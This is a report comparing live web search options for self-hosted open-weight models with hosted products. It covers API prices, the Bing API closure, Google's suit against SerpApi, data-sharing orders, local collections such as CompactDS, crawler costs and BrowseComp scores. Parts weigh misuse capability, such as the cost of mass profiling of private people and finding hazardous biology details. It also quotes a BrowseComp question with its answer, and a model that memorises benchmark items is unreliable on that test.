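The simplest way for a self-hosted user to add live web search is to pay for a search API. Several companies sell access for half a cent to a few cents per search, and anyone can connect an API to an open-weight model. It is less certain how long each service will stay available and whether its results match those in hosted products.

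### Where the results come from

Very few companies run their own index of the web, because collecting and refreshing billions of pages is expensive. Google and Microsoft dominate. Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, stopped using Microsoft's results in 2023 and now sells access to its own index. *Brave's Independent Search Index*, investment research from Sacra, puts the index at 40 billion pages, with more than 100 million updates a day.

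Other companies resell results from an index they do not own. SerpApi, the best known, uses automated software to collect (or "scrape") Google's results pages and sells the contents as structured data. Its business depends on Google being unable or not allowed to stop it.

Tavily, Exa and Linkup sell search designed for AI agents. Such services return text that a model can read directly, so the user does not have to write software to open each page and remove the menus and advertisements. Some of these services depend on other search providers. According to Sacra's *Bing API Deprecation Impacts Tavily*, Tavily does not own the search index it uses, so it has to find a replacement whenever a major supplier withdraws.

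### The closure of Microsoft's Bing search APIs

In 2025, Microsoft withdrew a service that let developers use its Bing search engine with any model. A program could send Bing a query and receive a list of web pages, images, videos or news stories. On May 12, Microsoft announced that it would shut the service down on August 11, and it immediately stopped accepting new customers. The notice, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Search APIs To Retire August 11, 2025* (2025), covered the free tier and the standard paid tiers.

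*Now AI agents are coming* (heise, 2025), citing insiders who spoke to Wired, reported that some large customers, such as the search engine DuckDuckGo, would keep their access for the long term while small developers lost theirs.

Microsoft directed everyone else to Grounding with Bing Search. An AI agent on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, decides whether a question needs a search, sends the query to Bing, and uses relevant passages to write an answer. The developer gets the answer, links to its source websites, and a link to the Bing query. According to documentation quoted by PPC Land (2025), a news site about online advertising, developers cannot access the raw content and can use the tool only within Azure's agent service.

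Those two conditions tied Bing to Microsoft's AI platform, so users can't feed Bing's results to an open-weight model on their own machine. They could ask the Azure agent questions and copy its answers, but then a hosted model, with whatever safeguards Microsoft applies, would be doing the searching and reading.

The replacement also cost more. Microsoft charged $35 per 1,000 searches, compared with $6, $15 or $25 on the old tiers that PPC Land lists, and customers had to pay for the agent service as well.

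A Microsoft spokesperson told Wired that the closure was part of a strategy to meet growing demand for AI applications. Brian Brown, Brave's chief operating officer, suspected that Microsoft was acting against competitors and concentrating on large customers. Brown was not a neutral observer, because Brave stood to gain from the closure, but the terms of the replacement are consistent with his suspicion.

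The owner of one of the two dominant indexes stopped selling raw results to most customers, with three months' notice, and offered search as a feature of its own AI platform. This is the best available evidence that search can become an advantage of hosted products. Nothing obvious prevents another index owner from doing the same.

Self-hosted users could still buy search after the closure. Brave was already selling results for $5 to $9 per 1,000 queries, which was cheaper than two of the three old Bing prices. Tavily lost a major source of search data but still sells its service. The main lasting effect was to make the market more dependent on Brave, a few newer companies and the resellers of Google's results.

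### Prices in 2026

Brave's *Getting started* page lists a price of $5 per 1,000 requests, with a $5 monthly credit that covers about 1,000 searches. Brave's earlier free tier allowed at least 2,000 queries a month.

Its main competitors charge similar prices, which Syftly's *Cheapest web search API* (2026) estimated in June from the providers' pricing pages. Kagi, a subscription search engine, charges more, according to CostBench's *Brave Search API vs Kagi Search API Pricing (2026)* (2026).

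| Service | Price per 1,000 searches | Price of 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | $5 | $0.50 |
| Linkup | about $5 | about $0.50 |
| Exa | $7 | $0.70 |
| Tavily | $8 | $0.80 |
| Kagi | $15 to $25 | $1.50 to $2.50 |
| Grounding with Bing Search (2025 price) | $35 | $3.50 |

The prices are only roughly comparable because one company's search may return short excerpts and another's much longer passages. A service that returns too little text forces the model to open more pages. SerpApi is missing because it sells monthly subscriptions, so Syftly left it out of its ranking.

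### What a research task costs

A task of 100 searches is a large one, with more than three times as many tool uses as the GISA benchmark allowed. The cost of search is the number of searches multiplied by the price of each:

100 × $5 / 1,000 = $0.50

The cost of running the model depends on the hardware. Suppose the user rents a suitable machine for $3 an hour and the task takes two hours. The model then costs $6, and the $0.50 spent on search is about 8% of the total. If the user instead owns a machine that draws one kilowatt, and electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, running the model for two hours costs $0.30. Search is then the larger expense, but the total is only $0.80, excluding the price of the machine.

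So price is not a meaningful barrier for someone with a single task. Brave's monthly credit would cover ten tasks of this size. Even at Microsoft's $35 rate, 100 searches would cost less than renting the machine.

Price matters more for misuse on a large scale. Running 100 searches on each of 10,000 people would take a million searches, which would cost $5,000 with Brave and $35,000 with Microsoft. Higher search prices could make some mass scams unprofitable, but they would do little to stop someone looking for one victim.

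### Terms of use

Search providers also limit what customers may do with the results. Microsoft required developers who used its replacement for the Bing APIs to display links to the source websites and to the Bing query. CostBench (2026) lists the right to store data among the hidden costs of Brave's service.

Terms like these mainly affect businesses, which have contracts and reputations to protect. A person planning a crime has little reason to follow the terms. The provider can close a customer's account for breaking them, but only if it notices the violation.

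### Google's lawsuit against SerpApi

Sacra's *Mandated Google Search APIs Impact SerpApi* explains that Google gives outside developers only limited official access to its search results. Resellers sell them further access. PPC Land's *Google sues SerpApi over search scraping in copyright lawsuit* (2025) reports that Google estimates one reseller, SerpApi, sends it hundreds of millions of automated requests a day, and that this volume grew by as much as 25,000% in two years.

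Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), accused SerpApi of getting around security measures that protect other people's copyrighted content in Google's results. The lock in this case is SearchGuard, a system that Google launched in January 2025 to block scrapers. According to MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit*, SerpApi replied that it does not bypass anything and that Google built its own search engine by scraping the public internet with bots.

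Google has lost twice so far. On July 20, 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed all of Google's claims, ruling that SearchGuard does not protect copyrighted work in the way the DMCA requires. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), the judge dismissed some claims permanently and let Google refile others. Google filed a new version focused on licensed content in its results, and the judge dismissed that too in November.

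These rulings do not make scraping legal. The Next Web's *Google scraped the web to build itself* went too far in July when it announced that a court had "said others can scrape Google". Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the November ruling was mainly about whether Google had alleged enough facts to support a DMCA claim. The judge gave Google until November 30 to file another version, or the case would end permanently. For now, SerpApi (2026) says it will continue to serve developers and AI companies.

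Reddit, whose forums contain much first-hand advice and personal detail, sued SerpApi in October 2025. The suit also names Perplexity, which runs an AI search product, so hosted products face some of the same legal risk as the resellers. toolongdidntread's *Google Won't Give Up Odd War Against AI Web Scraping* notes that Reddit is relying on the DMCA as well. That argument may not help Reddit much if other judges read the law as the California court did.

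### Google's technical measures

Google has had more success blocking scrapers with technology than in court. In September 2026, *Google More Successful In Blocking Scrapers & Tracking Tools* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google seemed to be stopping more scrapers, including those used for AI. A month later, *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now* (Schwartz, 2026) found that many tools still weren't fully working.

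The best figures come from companies that track where websites rank in Google's results by loading results pages automatically, much as SerpApi does. One such company, DemandSphere, found that Google was returning wrong results on about 11% of the pages it collected each day. *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DemandSphere's founder, Ray Grieselhuber, calls the period since early September the worst in more than 20 years of such work. Another company, Nozzle, counted wrong results on 8% of pages. Both companies sell this kind of data and have an interest in explaining its failures, but their separate counts are fairly close.

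Grieselhuber's explanation is that Google does not want AI companies to use its results to answer questions in real time. If that is right, self-hosted users who buy Google results from a reseller are affected by a dispute between much larger companies.

Wrong results can do more harm than blocked requests. Software can report a failed request and retry it, but a model may treat a page of wrong results as real. If 11% of results pages were wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of getting at least one wrong page in ten searches would be 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. A capable model might notice that the results did not fit the query and search again. The 11% figure also comes from rank checks, and a reseller that filters its data better could have a lower error rate.

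None of this directly affects Brave, which has its own index. Google can make its results harder to resell but can't remove the alternatives, so its measures are more likely to reduce the quality of bought search than to end the supply.

### The US order to share Google's data

Courts and regulators are also pushing Google to share more. In a case brought by the US Department of Justice, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. According to *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, the judgment requires Google to give "Qualified Competitors" limited data about its index and certain data about how people use its search engine. Google must also license its search results to them for five years. To be approved as a Qualified Competitor, a company has to show that it will compete with Google in search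 or AI. Google does not have to hand over its ranking methods or trained models.

This help had not started by the spring of 2026. In January, Google asked to pause the data-sharing and licensing duties while it appealed. Mehta refused in May, partly because both duties were "still months away", as MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports. Google could ask again.

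The appeal could overturn the order. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on October 21, defends the order's data-sharing and licensing requirements and its coverage of some generative AI products. Brave, Microsoft, OpenAI and SerpApi are among the many outside parties that filed briefs. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

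A self-hosted user would not qualify for any of this directly and may not benefit indirectly. Google (2025) argued in a court filing that approved competitors should not be allowed to sell or share its index data, or use licensed results for other purposes, because this would undermine the remedy and put users' privacy and security at risk. Under restrictions like these, a company such as OpenAI could use Google's results to improve its hosted product but could not resell them to people running their own models, so the order would increase the advantage of hosted search. If approved companies could resell the results through a search API, self-hosted users would gain a legal and more reliable source.

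### European data sharing and open indexes

On July 16, 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must share ranking, query, click and view data with rival search engines, and it rejected Google's attempt to exclude AI chatbots.

Under the program that the order replaces, Google released data once a quarter, and it was 4.5 months old on average when buyers received it. A query appeared only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words within 13 months. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this threshold removed almost every rare search. Under the new rules, approved companies get daily records for up to five years, at a price based on Google's costs.

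Rare searches matter here because, as the biology results suggested, search helps a knowledgeable model most with details that appear in very few places. A smaller search engine could get better at finding such details by learning which pages people choose for unusual queries. But the data records searches and clicks and doesn't include the pages themselves, so a company still needs its own index to make full use of it.

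Access is also tightly controlled. Search engines that license the data from January 2027 must pass external audits, according to *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026). *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026) reports that Google asked an EU court in late September to suspend the order. Individuals running their own models could benefit only if a search engine used the data to improve results it sells to the public.

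An open index, which anyone could use, would help self-hosted users more directly by protecting them from a repeat of the Bing closure. In 2025, the EU-funded Open Web Search project planned to present one that year, and the European search engines Ecosia and Qwant were working together on another. The value of such an index would depend on its size and how often it was updated, and it would have to be very large to compete with Brave's, let alone Google's.

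### Is bought search as good as hosted search?

No known independent tests compare these services with the search inside ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini while keeping the model the same. Syftly's relevance scores of 14.89 for Brave and 14.39 for Exa suggest that the two are similar, but Syftly compares search APIs only with each other.

Indirect evidence suggests that the gap may be small for some hosted products. In 2025, heise reported that the AI companies Cohere, Perplexity and Mistral were using Brave's search API. A self-hosted user can buy results from the same index for half a cent per search. The fusion test also found little difference between retrieval systems, though it did not include a hosted product's own search. Hosted products may still do better, because their developers can combine several sources and spend more on sorting and filtering the results.

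Google is the most likely exception, because it can connect Gemini to its own index without a reseller. This access could matter most for identifying private people, since even a much smaller index will usually contain a suitable page for widely published facts.

The missing comparison is S(O,R) − S(O,r), defined earlier as the gain to an open-weight model from replacing bought search with hosted search. Outside researchers can't easily measure this gain when a company doesn't release its raw search results. Grounding with Bing Search, for instance, returns a finished answer, so researchers can't give an open-weight model the same material and see how well it does.

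## Building search: local document collections and private crawlers

A search company can raise its prices or withdraw its service, as Microsoft did in 2025. Someone running a self-hosted model can avoid that risk by searching a local collection of documents. The collection's usefulness depends on which documents the user can obtain and how well the machine can search them.

### How a machine searches stored text

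The simplest method looks for documents that contain the words in the query. It works poorly when the query and the document use different words for the same thing, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Many research systems therefore compare meanings. A small model called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system then turns the user's question into a vector and looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to it.

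Large collections make this hard because the vectors take up so much memory. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, describe CompactDS, a collection of 639 million documents that runs on a single machine. It contains about 380 billion words from web pages, books, textbooks, academic papers, computer code and online forums. The researchers split the text into 1.9 billion passages of up to 256 words. Each passage's vector has 768 numbers, and each number takes up four bytes:

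1.9 billion × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 5.8 trillion bytes

Lyu and colleagues give the total as 5.4 TB because they count in slightly larger units. Very few machines have that much memory, and reading all of it from disk for every question would be far too slow.

Their system therefore searches in two steps. The first step searches a compressed copy of the vectors. To compress a vector, the system cuts it into short pieces and replaces each piece with a code for the most similar entry in a small catalog of typical pieces. A passage needs about 250 bytes instead of 3,072, and the whole index fits in 456 GB of memory. The index also groups similar vectors together, so the system checks only some of the groups for each question.

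Compression makes the comparison less precise, so the first step produces only a shortlist of up to 1,000 passages. In the second step, the system ranks the shortlist using uncompressed vectors from a larger encoder, which it reads from disk, and gives the top few passages to the language model. Each search takes less than a second. The memory figure doesn't include disk storage, and the larger encoder's vectors would fill about 30 TB at full precision. The system can instead recompute them as needed, which takes longer.

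An even smaller version of the index, which needs 125 GB of memory, scored one point lower on average across five tests. An earlier open collection, MassiveDS, needed more than 12 TB of memory for fast searches because it used uncompressed vectors and included much low-quality web text. Lyu and colleagues chose better documents and cut the web portion from 894 billion words to 172 billion, and CompactDS still did slightly better than MassiveDS on the one test they could compare.

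### What CompactDS added to exam scores

Lyu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on five sets of exam questions. They compared how it scored without retrieval, with Google Search and with CompactDS.

| Test | No retrieval | Google Search | CompactDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.9 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| MMLU Pro (harder, with more reasoning) | 39.8 | 42.8 | 53.1 |
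| AGI Eval (school and law entrance exams) | 56.2 | 59.7 | 58.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.9 | 51.4 | 55.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.9 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| Average | 48.3 | 51.3 | 55.1 |

The largest gain was on MMLU Pro, where the score rose by 13.3 points, or 33%. Lyu and colleagues report a 14% relative gain on GPQA, but the scores in the table give about 8%. The 14% figure is the gain in the average score.

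Models can benefit from searching text similar to their training data, partly because they fail to learn much of the information in that data during training. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models search standard training datasets, most of them openly available. On MMLU, this helped about as much as using five times more computing power for training. A self-hosted user can therefore make up for some of a small model's poor memory with text that anyone can download.

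The benefit shrinks as models improve. CompactDS raised the average by 6.8 points for the small model but only 2.4 points for Llama 3.3 70B, which is almost nine times larger. Both models date from 2024, and the open-weight models of late 2026 store far more knowledge, so the gain on general exam questions would probably be smaller now.

Biology, the subject closest to the main misuse concerns, showed no benefit. Lyu and colleagues tried CompactDS with four models on GPQA's biology questions. One model's score stayed the same and the other three fell by 4 to 6 points. With only 78 questions, a fall of 5 points is about four answers, and chance could explain much of it. The questions also test reasoning and were designed to be hard to look up, so they are a poor test of whether a local collection would help someone find a detail from a particular paper.

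### Was the comparison with Google fair?

CompactDS beat Google Search on four of the five tests, but some choices in the experiment put Google at a disadvantage. Many of the pages Google found would not load because of errors or bot checks. A commercial service that delivers page text might have avoided some of these failures.

The researchers also filtered Google's results more strictly for contamination, removing any paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the question. For CompactDS, they removed a paragraph only if it overlapped heavily with a question. The stricter rule lowered Google's score on MMLU Pro from 46.4 to 42.8, but that can't explain the whole gap, since CompactDS scored 53.1.

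In the main comparison, the system sent each exam question to Google unchanged, and some were long and complicated. When the researchers let the model break a question into up to three shorter queries, its score on the science and technology part of MMLU rose from 61.8 to 72.5, above the 66.8 it reached with CompactDS, but its average over all five tests barely changed.

QwQ 32B, a stronger open-weight model, scored nearly the same with Google as with CompactDS. Both raised its score on the hardest GPQA questions from 58.1 to 63.1. On 500 mathematics problems, it scored 94.0 with Google and 93.2 with CompactDS.

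*Search-E1* (2026) found a similarly small difference with a model trained to search. The researchers trained one version of a 3-billion-parameter model with a local copy of Wikipedia and another with Google Search, then tested each with the source it had trained on. On questions that require facts from several pages, the Wikipedia version answered 38.2% correctly and the Google version 38.9%. Researchers usually write such questions from Wikipedia articles, which favors the local copy.

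So a good local collection can match ordinary web search on questions about established knowledge. Neither experiment used the search built into a hosted product, and neither included questions about anything recent.

### Smaller collections and missed documents

Someone interested in one subject doesn't need a collection the size of CompactDS. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues (2026), in *As We May Search*, tested local search on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Converting a million short passages into vectors took 47.5 minutes, and a typical search then took 41 milliseconds. They conclude that local search is limited by the range of documents a user can store, not by how well the machine searches them.

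Their results only partly support this. Their quality score, which reaches 1 when the most relevant documents come first, fell from 0.99 with 1,000 passages to 0.91 with 100,000 and 0.74 with a million, because larger collections contain more passages that look relevant but aren't. Every test collection also contained the right passages, but a real user would often search for something the collection does not have.

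Compressing the index causes further misses. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a search system covering about 200 million web pages and reports that compressed indexes can fit in 6 to 13 GB. On collections of 100 million web documents, however, such indexes find the closest match for only 88 to 91% of queries. A miss matters more for a detail that appears in a single paper than for a widely published fact, which the next-best page will probably also contain. In biology, search seemed to help knowledgeable models most with such single-paper details.

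### Which scientific papers are available in bulk

Several organizations let people download large parts of the scientific literature, mainly so that researchers can analyze it. PubMed Central, a US government archive of biomedical papers, has an open-access subset of articles whose licenses allow some reuse. arXiv offers bulk downloads of its preprints, which are mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, with some in biology. Semantic Scholar, a search service from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, publishes datasets that include the text of open-access papers. OpenAlex is broader, covering hundreds of millions of works, but it is mainly a catalog of titles, authors, citations and, for many works, abstracts.

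The difference between a catalog and a library of full papers shows up in the contents of CompactDS.

| Source in CompactDS | Documents | Words | Average words per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-access papers, via Semantic Scholar | 7.8 million | 49.7 billion | about 6,400 |
| arXiv | 1.6 million | 11.3 billion | about 7,100 |
| PubMed | 58.6 million | 3.6 billion | about 60 |

The first two sources evidently contain whole papers, but the PubMed entries are too short to hold much more than titles and abstracts. An abstract usually gives a study's main finding but leaves out most of the method, so a collection can appear to cover biomedicine thoroughly while lacking the details needed to repeat an experiment.

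Many other papers, including much of the older literature, are available in full only to subscribers. Hosted products have an advantage with these papers only if their developers have paid for access. A local copy, however, remains available if the publisher later withdraws or restricts the paper.

### Open systems for searching the literature

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a small open-weight model can answer questions using open-access papers. The system searches 45 million papers, drafts an answer with citations, reviews the draft and searches again to fill the gaps. On questions that require combining several papers, its 8-billion-parameter version scored 5% higher for correctness than GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading hosted models. It also scored 7% higher than PaperQA2, another open-source literature system, which usually relies on hosted models to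 read the papers it finds.

Experts also compared the systems' answers with answers written by other experts. They preferred the small OpenScholar model's answers 51% of the time. They preferred GPT-4o's answers 32% of the time when it worked alone and 70% of the time when it used OpenScholar's retrieval.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o answered from stored knowledge, and most of the references it gave did not exist. The result shows that a small model with a good collection can beat a much larger one without search. Hosted products have since added search agents that read papers, and no known study compares those agents with an open system restricted to freely available papers. The jump from 32% to 70% suggests that a self-hosted user with the same collection would still benefit from a better model.

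No known study has given a large local collection of papers to a model whose training data excluded hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues supplied their filtered models with the right abstract each time. A test with millions of papers would show how often such a model could find the right paper itself.

### What it costs to copy part of the web

Papers are easy to store because they rarely change. Covering the rest of the web requires a crawler, a program that visits pages, saves them and follows their links.

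Many builders start with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes large samples of the web for anyone to download. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a release of 2.14 billion pages from 40 million hosts. That is about a twentieth the size of Brave's index, although combining several releases would cover more. The extracted text alone is almost 6 TB compressed. *FineWeb* and similar projects publish cleaned versions, and *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers researchers free search over two stored collections of English web pages, so not everyone has to process the raw data.

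Running a crawler can be cheap. In *Crawling a billion web pages in just over 24 hours, in 2025* (2025), the programmer Andrew Chan reports collecting 1.005 billion pages with 12 rented machines for $462. Chan limited the crawl to about a million popular sites to avoid burdening small ones, cut long pages short so they would fit in storage, and skipped content that loads only when a browser runs a page's code. The crawl saved the pages but did not include a way to search them.

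Building something searchable costs more. *Inside the laundry room, where a new search engine challenges Google* (Smith, 2025) profiles Ryan Pearce, who runs a public search engine from home on mostly second-hand equipment.

| Project | Size | Cost | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan's crawl | 1 billion pages | $462 | Collecting the pages once |
| Pearce's search engine | 2 billion entries | $5,000 | Hardware for searching them |
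| Estimate in *Open Source Search (Summary)* | The whole web | $100,000 to $1 million | Building and hosting search by meaning |

Pearce's machine has half a terabyte of memory, about as much as CompactDS needs. The index relies mainly on keyword search, with a language model to suggest related terms, because an attempt at vector search gave poor results. Pearce also told Smith that someone in China had asked about using the engine as an uncensored source of search results for a language model, though there is no sign that the person intended harm.

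The highest cost estimate comes from *Open Source Search (Summary)* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. It is a rough figure for a system nobody had built, and most of the money would be spent on computing vectors for every page.

None of these figures includes years of updates, and a private builder can afford a large snapshot much more easily than a current one. Repeating Chan's crawl every week would cost about $24,000 a year, before any indexing. Even Kagi, which employs a team to build its index, has to limit its updates. *Crawling 100M pages at Kagi*, an engineer's account, describes a system that handles more than 100 million pages a month and has to choose which ones to revisit, because constantly checking them all would cost too much.

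### Blocked crawlers and licensed ones

Website owners have become less willing to let crawlers in. Many use a file called robots.txt to list what crawlers may not visit, though crawlers can ignore it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 13.4% of the 100,000 most popular sites, and 25.2% of the top 1,000, used this file to disallow GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data. Fewer sites, about 6%, disallowed the programs that fetch pages when a ChatGPT or Claude user asks a question.

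Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, can enforce such choices by refusing a crawler's requests. Its *Content Independence Day* (2025) announced that the company would block AI crawlers by default unless their operators paid. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission* explains that crawlers could previously access any site whose owner had not chosen to block them.

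A year later, Cloudflare divided AI crawlers by purpose. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* sets out new defaults that took effect on September 15, 2026 for sites joining the service. On pages with advertisements, Cloudflare blocks crawlers that collect training data and agents that fetch pages for a user, but admits crawlers that build search indexes. It blocks unverified crawlers by default, whatever their purpose. To get a crawler verified, its operator has to identify it honestly and not abuse its access.

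These rules favor large companies in some ways. A company such as OpenAI can pay for access or sign a license, and some news sites already block the well-known AI crawlers except one whose owner has a deal with them. An individual building a private index has no such deal, and someone planning a crime has a strong reason not to register with a company that monitors crawlers.

The rules don't always help the largest companies. Google uses one crawler for both search and training, so it now loses access to Cloudflare sites that choose to block training. Lee and Becker argue that combined crawlers had given established search companies an unfair advantage, because small sites had to accept training to appear in search results. When sites block agents, a hosted product's model may also be unable to open a page that its search has found. A small search company that identifies itself could gain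 an advantage.

Blocking crawlers does not affect copies that people have already made. Old Common Crawl releases and datasets such as CompactDS still contain pages from sites that have since blocked crawlers. The restrictions therefore make private indexes less current but remove little established knowledge from them.

### What a local collection can replace

A local collection is a good substitute for hosted search when the information is settled and openly published, such as textbook science or the findings of open-access papers. It helps most if the model is small, if its developer filtered the subject out of the training data, or if the user needs a detail from an obscure paper in the collection.

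Recent information is harder to cover. Common Crawl collected the August 2026 pages between August 7 and 20 and released them on August 24, so they were 4 to 17 days old at release. A description of a software flaw published on August 21 could not appear until a later release. A user can download a narrow source, such as a public list of flaws, every day, but has to know in advance which sources will matter.

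Information about private individuals is the hardest to replace. Much of it is on social networks that require a login or limit automated access, and nobody can store every page that might mention a future target. As the formula from Lermen and colleagues showed, a system can also name the wrong person if the right one isn't in the collection it searches. Someone running a self-hosted model would therefore still need live search, either through a commercial service or by hand with an ordinary search engine.

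## Whether open-weight models use search as well as hosted ones

Good search results help only if the model can use them well, and in 2025 open-weight models were seriously weak at this. By late 2026 the best of them scored about as well as the best hosted models on the most widely used test of web research, although smaller open-weight models still fell well behind when searching very large collections.

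### What searching well involves

One question in BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of web research, asks for a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, received help from selfless ascetics, is known for his humor, and had a short-lived television show between the 1960s and the 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man.

A single search for the whole description is unlikely to work. A good search agent splits it into clues and starts with one that rules out most candidates. If a search for "ascetics" finds nothing useful, it tries "monks". It then checks each candidate against the other clues, decides which pages to trust, and stops when one fits them all. *AgentFugue* (2026) adds that the agent has to follow links between very different pages and reconcile evidence that is incomplete or contradictory.

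A model's success depends heavily on how long it keeps searching. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp*, a page of results from a company that gives developers access to many models, describes a run that made two broad searches for the Plastic Man question, found many possible characters, and reached its limit without answering. Using the same search service throughout, Claude Opus 5 scored 35.8% on the benchmark when limited to one turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25.

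### How training teaches a model to search

Developers often begin by training a model to imitate recorded examples of successful searches. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions with a search tool and receives a reward when its final answer is correct, so nobody has to grade each query. The model gradually becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that lead to correct answers.

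Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes a search agent from a Chinese developer that learned mainly in this way. To discourage needless searching, Moonshot reduced the reward for early steps in long searches:

reward for step i = r × γ^(T − i)

Here r is the reward for the final answer, T is the number of steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95 and r is 1, the first step of a successful search receives 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, when the search takes 10 steps, and 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38, when it takes 20. The model therefore learns to favor shorter searches. If wrong answers get no reward, a long search that succeeds still gets more than a short one that fails.

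This training requires questions that are hard to answer but easy to check, and good ones take work to produce. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse better using browsing data that OpenAI had created for its deep research product. An outsider would have needed a substitute for that data, though several groups have since published their own.

### BrowseComp scores in 2026

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, science and entertainment. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's deep research could solve them.

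Models now answer about nine in ten questions. The scores below come from a public list kept by Steel.dev, which makes browser software for AI agents.

| Model | Open weights? | Score | Reported | Search tools described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra (four agents) | No | 92.2% | July 2026 | Not specified |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 91.5% | September 2026 | Not specified |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 91.2% | July 2026 | Not specified |
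| Claude Opus 5 | No | 90.8% | July 2026 | Web search, page fetching and code execution |
| AREX-2 | Yes | 84.0% | September 2026 | Openly published agent software |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 83.4% | April 2026 | Not specified |

The list runs to early October, so it leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Among the systems it includes, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored within about a point of the best hosted one.

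These are mostly developers' own figures, and each developer chose its own search tools and limits. Claude Opus 5, for example, could use up to 10 million tokens per question. How a system handles earlier material in a long search also affects the score. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 scored 69.0% when the software condensed that material and 78.6% when it discarded it. Kimi K3's result depended less on such choices, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 90.4% with no special handling of old material.

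A high score for an open-weight model can also depend on software that its developer keeps private. Kimi K2.6 scored 86.3% with a hosted system that coordinates many copies of the model, but people who download the model do not get that system.

### Separating the model from the search engine

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) made the comparison fairer by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 web pages. They kept 830 BrowseComp questions. On average, each question has about six pages that contain evidence and 76 that look relevant but don't help. They used OpenAI's o3 to suggest the evidence pages and had people check them, which might slightly favor OpenAI's models.

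Every model used the same two search engines. One matched keywords, and the other, built on an encoder called Qwen3-Embedding-8B, compared meanings.

| Model | Open weights? | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Searches per question, by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | No | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 28.7% | 42.9% | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
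| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |

The earlier formula can split the gap between GPT-5 with the better engine and gpt-oss with the worse one:

70.1 − 28.7 = (70.1 − 55.9) + (55.9 − 28.7) = 14.2 + 27.2

The better search engine, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, accounts for 14.2 points of the difference and the better model for 27.2. The split is the same whichever is changed first, because both models gained 14.2 points from the better engine. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is free to download, so a self-hosted user in August 2025 could have gained those 14.2 points too, leaving the model as the remaining handicap.

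The weaker models had more trouble finding evidence than reading it. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B all the relevant pages, its score rose from 10.4% to 83.3%. The score of GPT-4.1, an older hosted model, rose from 35.4% to 93.5%. The gap between the two models shrank from 25 points to 10, and more than half of the remaining gap came from questions whose pages were too long for Qwen3-32B's input. When it had to search for itself, Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one search per question, despite instructions to use the search tool.

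At its lowest reasoning setting, the gpt-oss model made about two searches per question and scored 24.9%, compared with 18 searches and 42.9% at its highest. Its stated confidence also differed from its accuracy by about 40 percentage points, compared with 9 for GPT-5. A model that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer is likely to stop searching too soon.

### Smaller open-weight models on larger collections

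In November 2026, Vuong, Pham and colleagues repeated this kind of test with newer models in their paper *CORE*. CORE is software that searches long passages but gives the model only the most relevant part of each, and lets it request more. Their test included two much larger collections, each with its own set of questions.

| Collection | Number of documents | GPT-5.4 (hosted) | Qwen3.8-27B (open) | Tongyi DeepResearch (open) |
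|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 | 94.9% | 87.1% | 80.1% |
| Wikipedia | 6.1 million | 51.3% | 34.1% | 28.5% |
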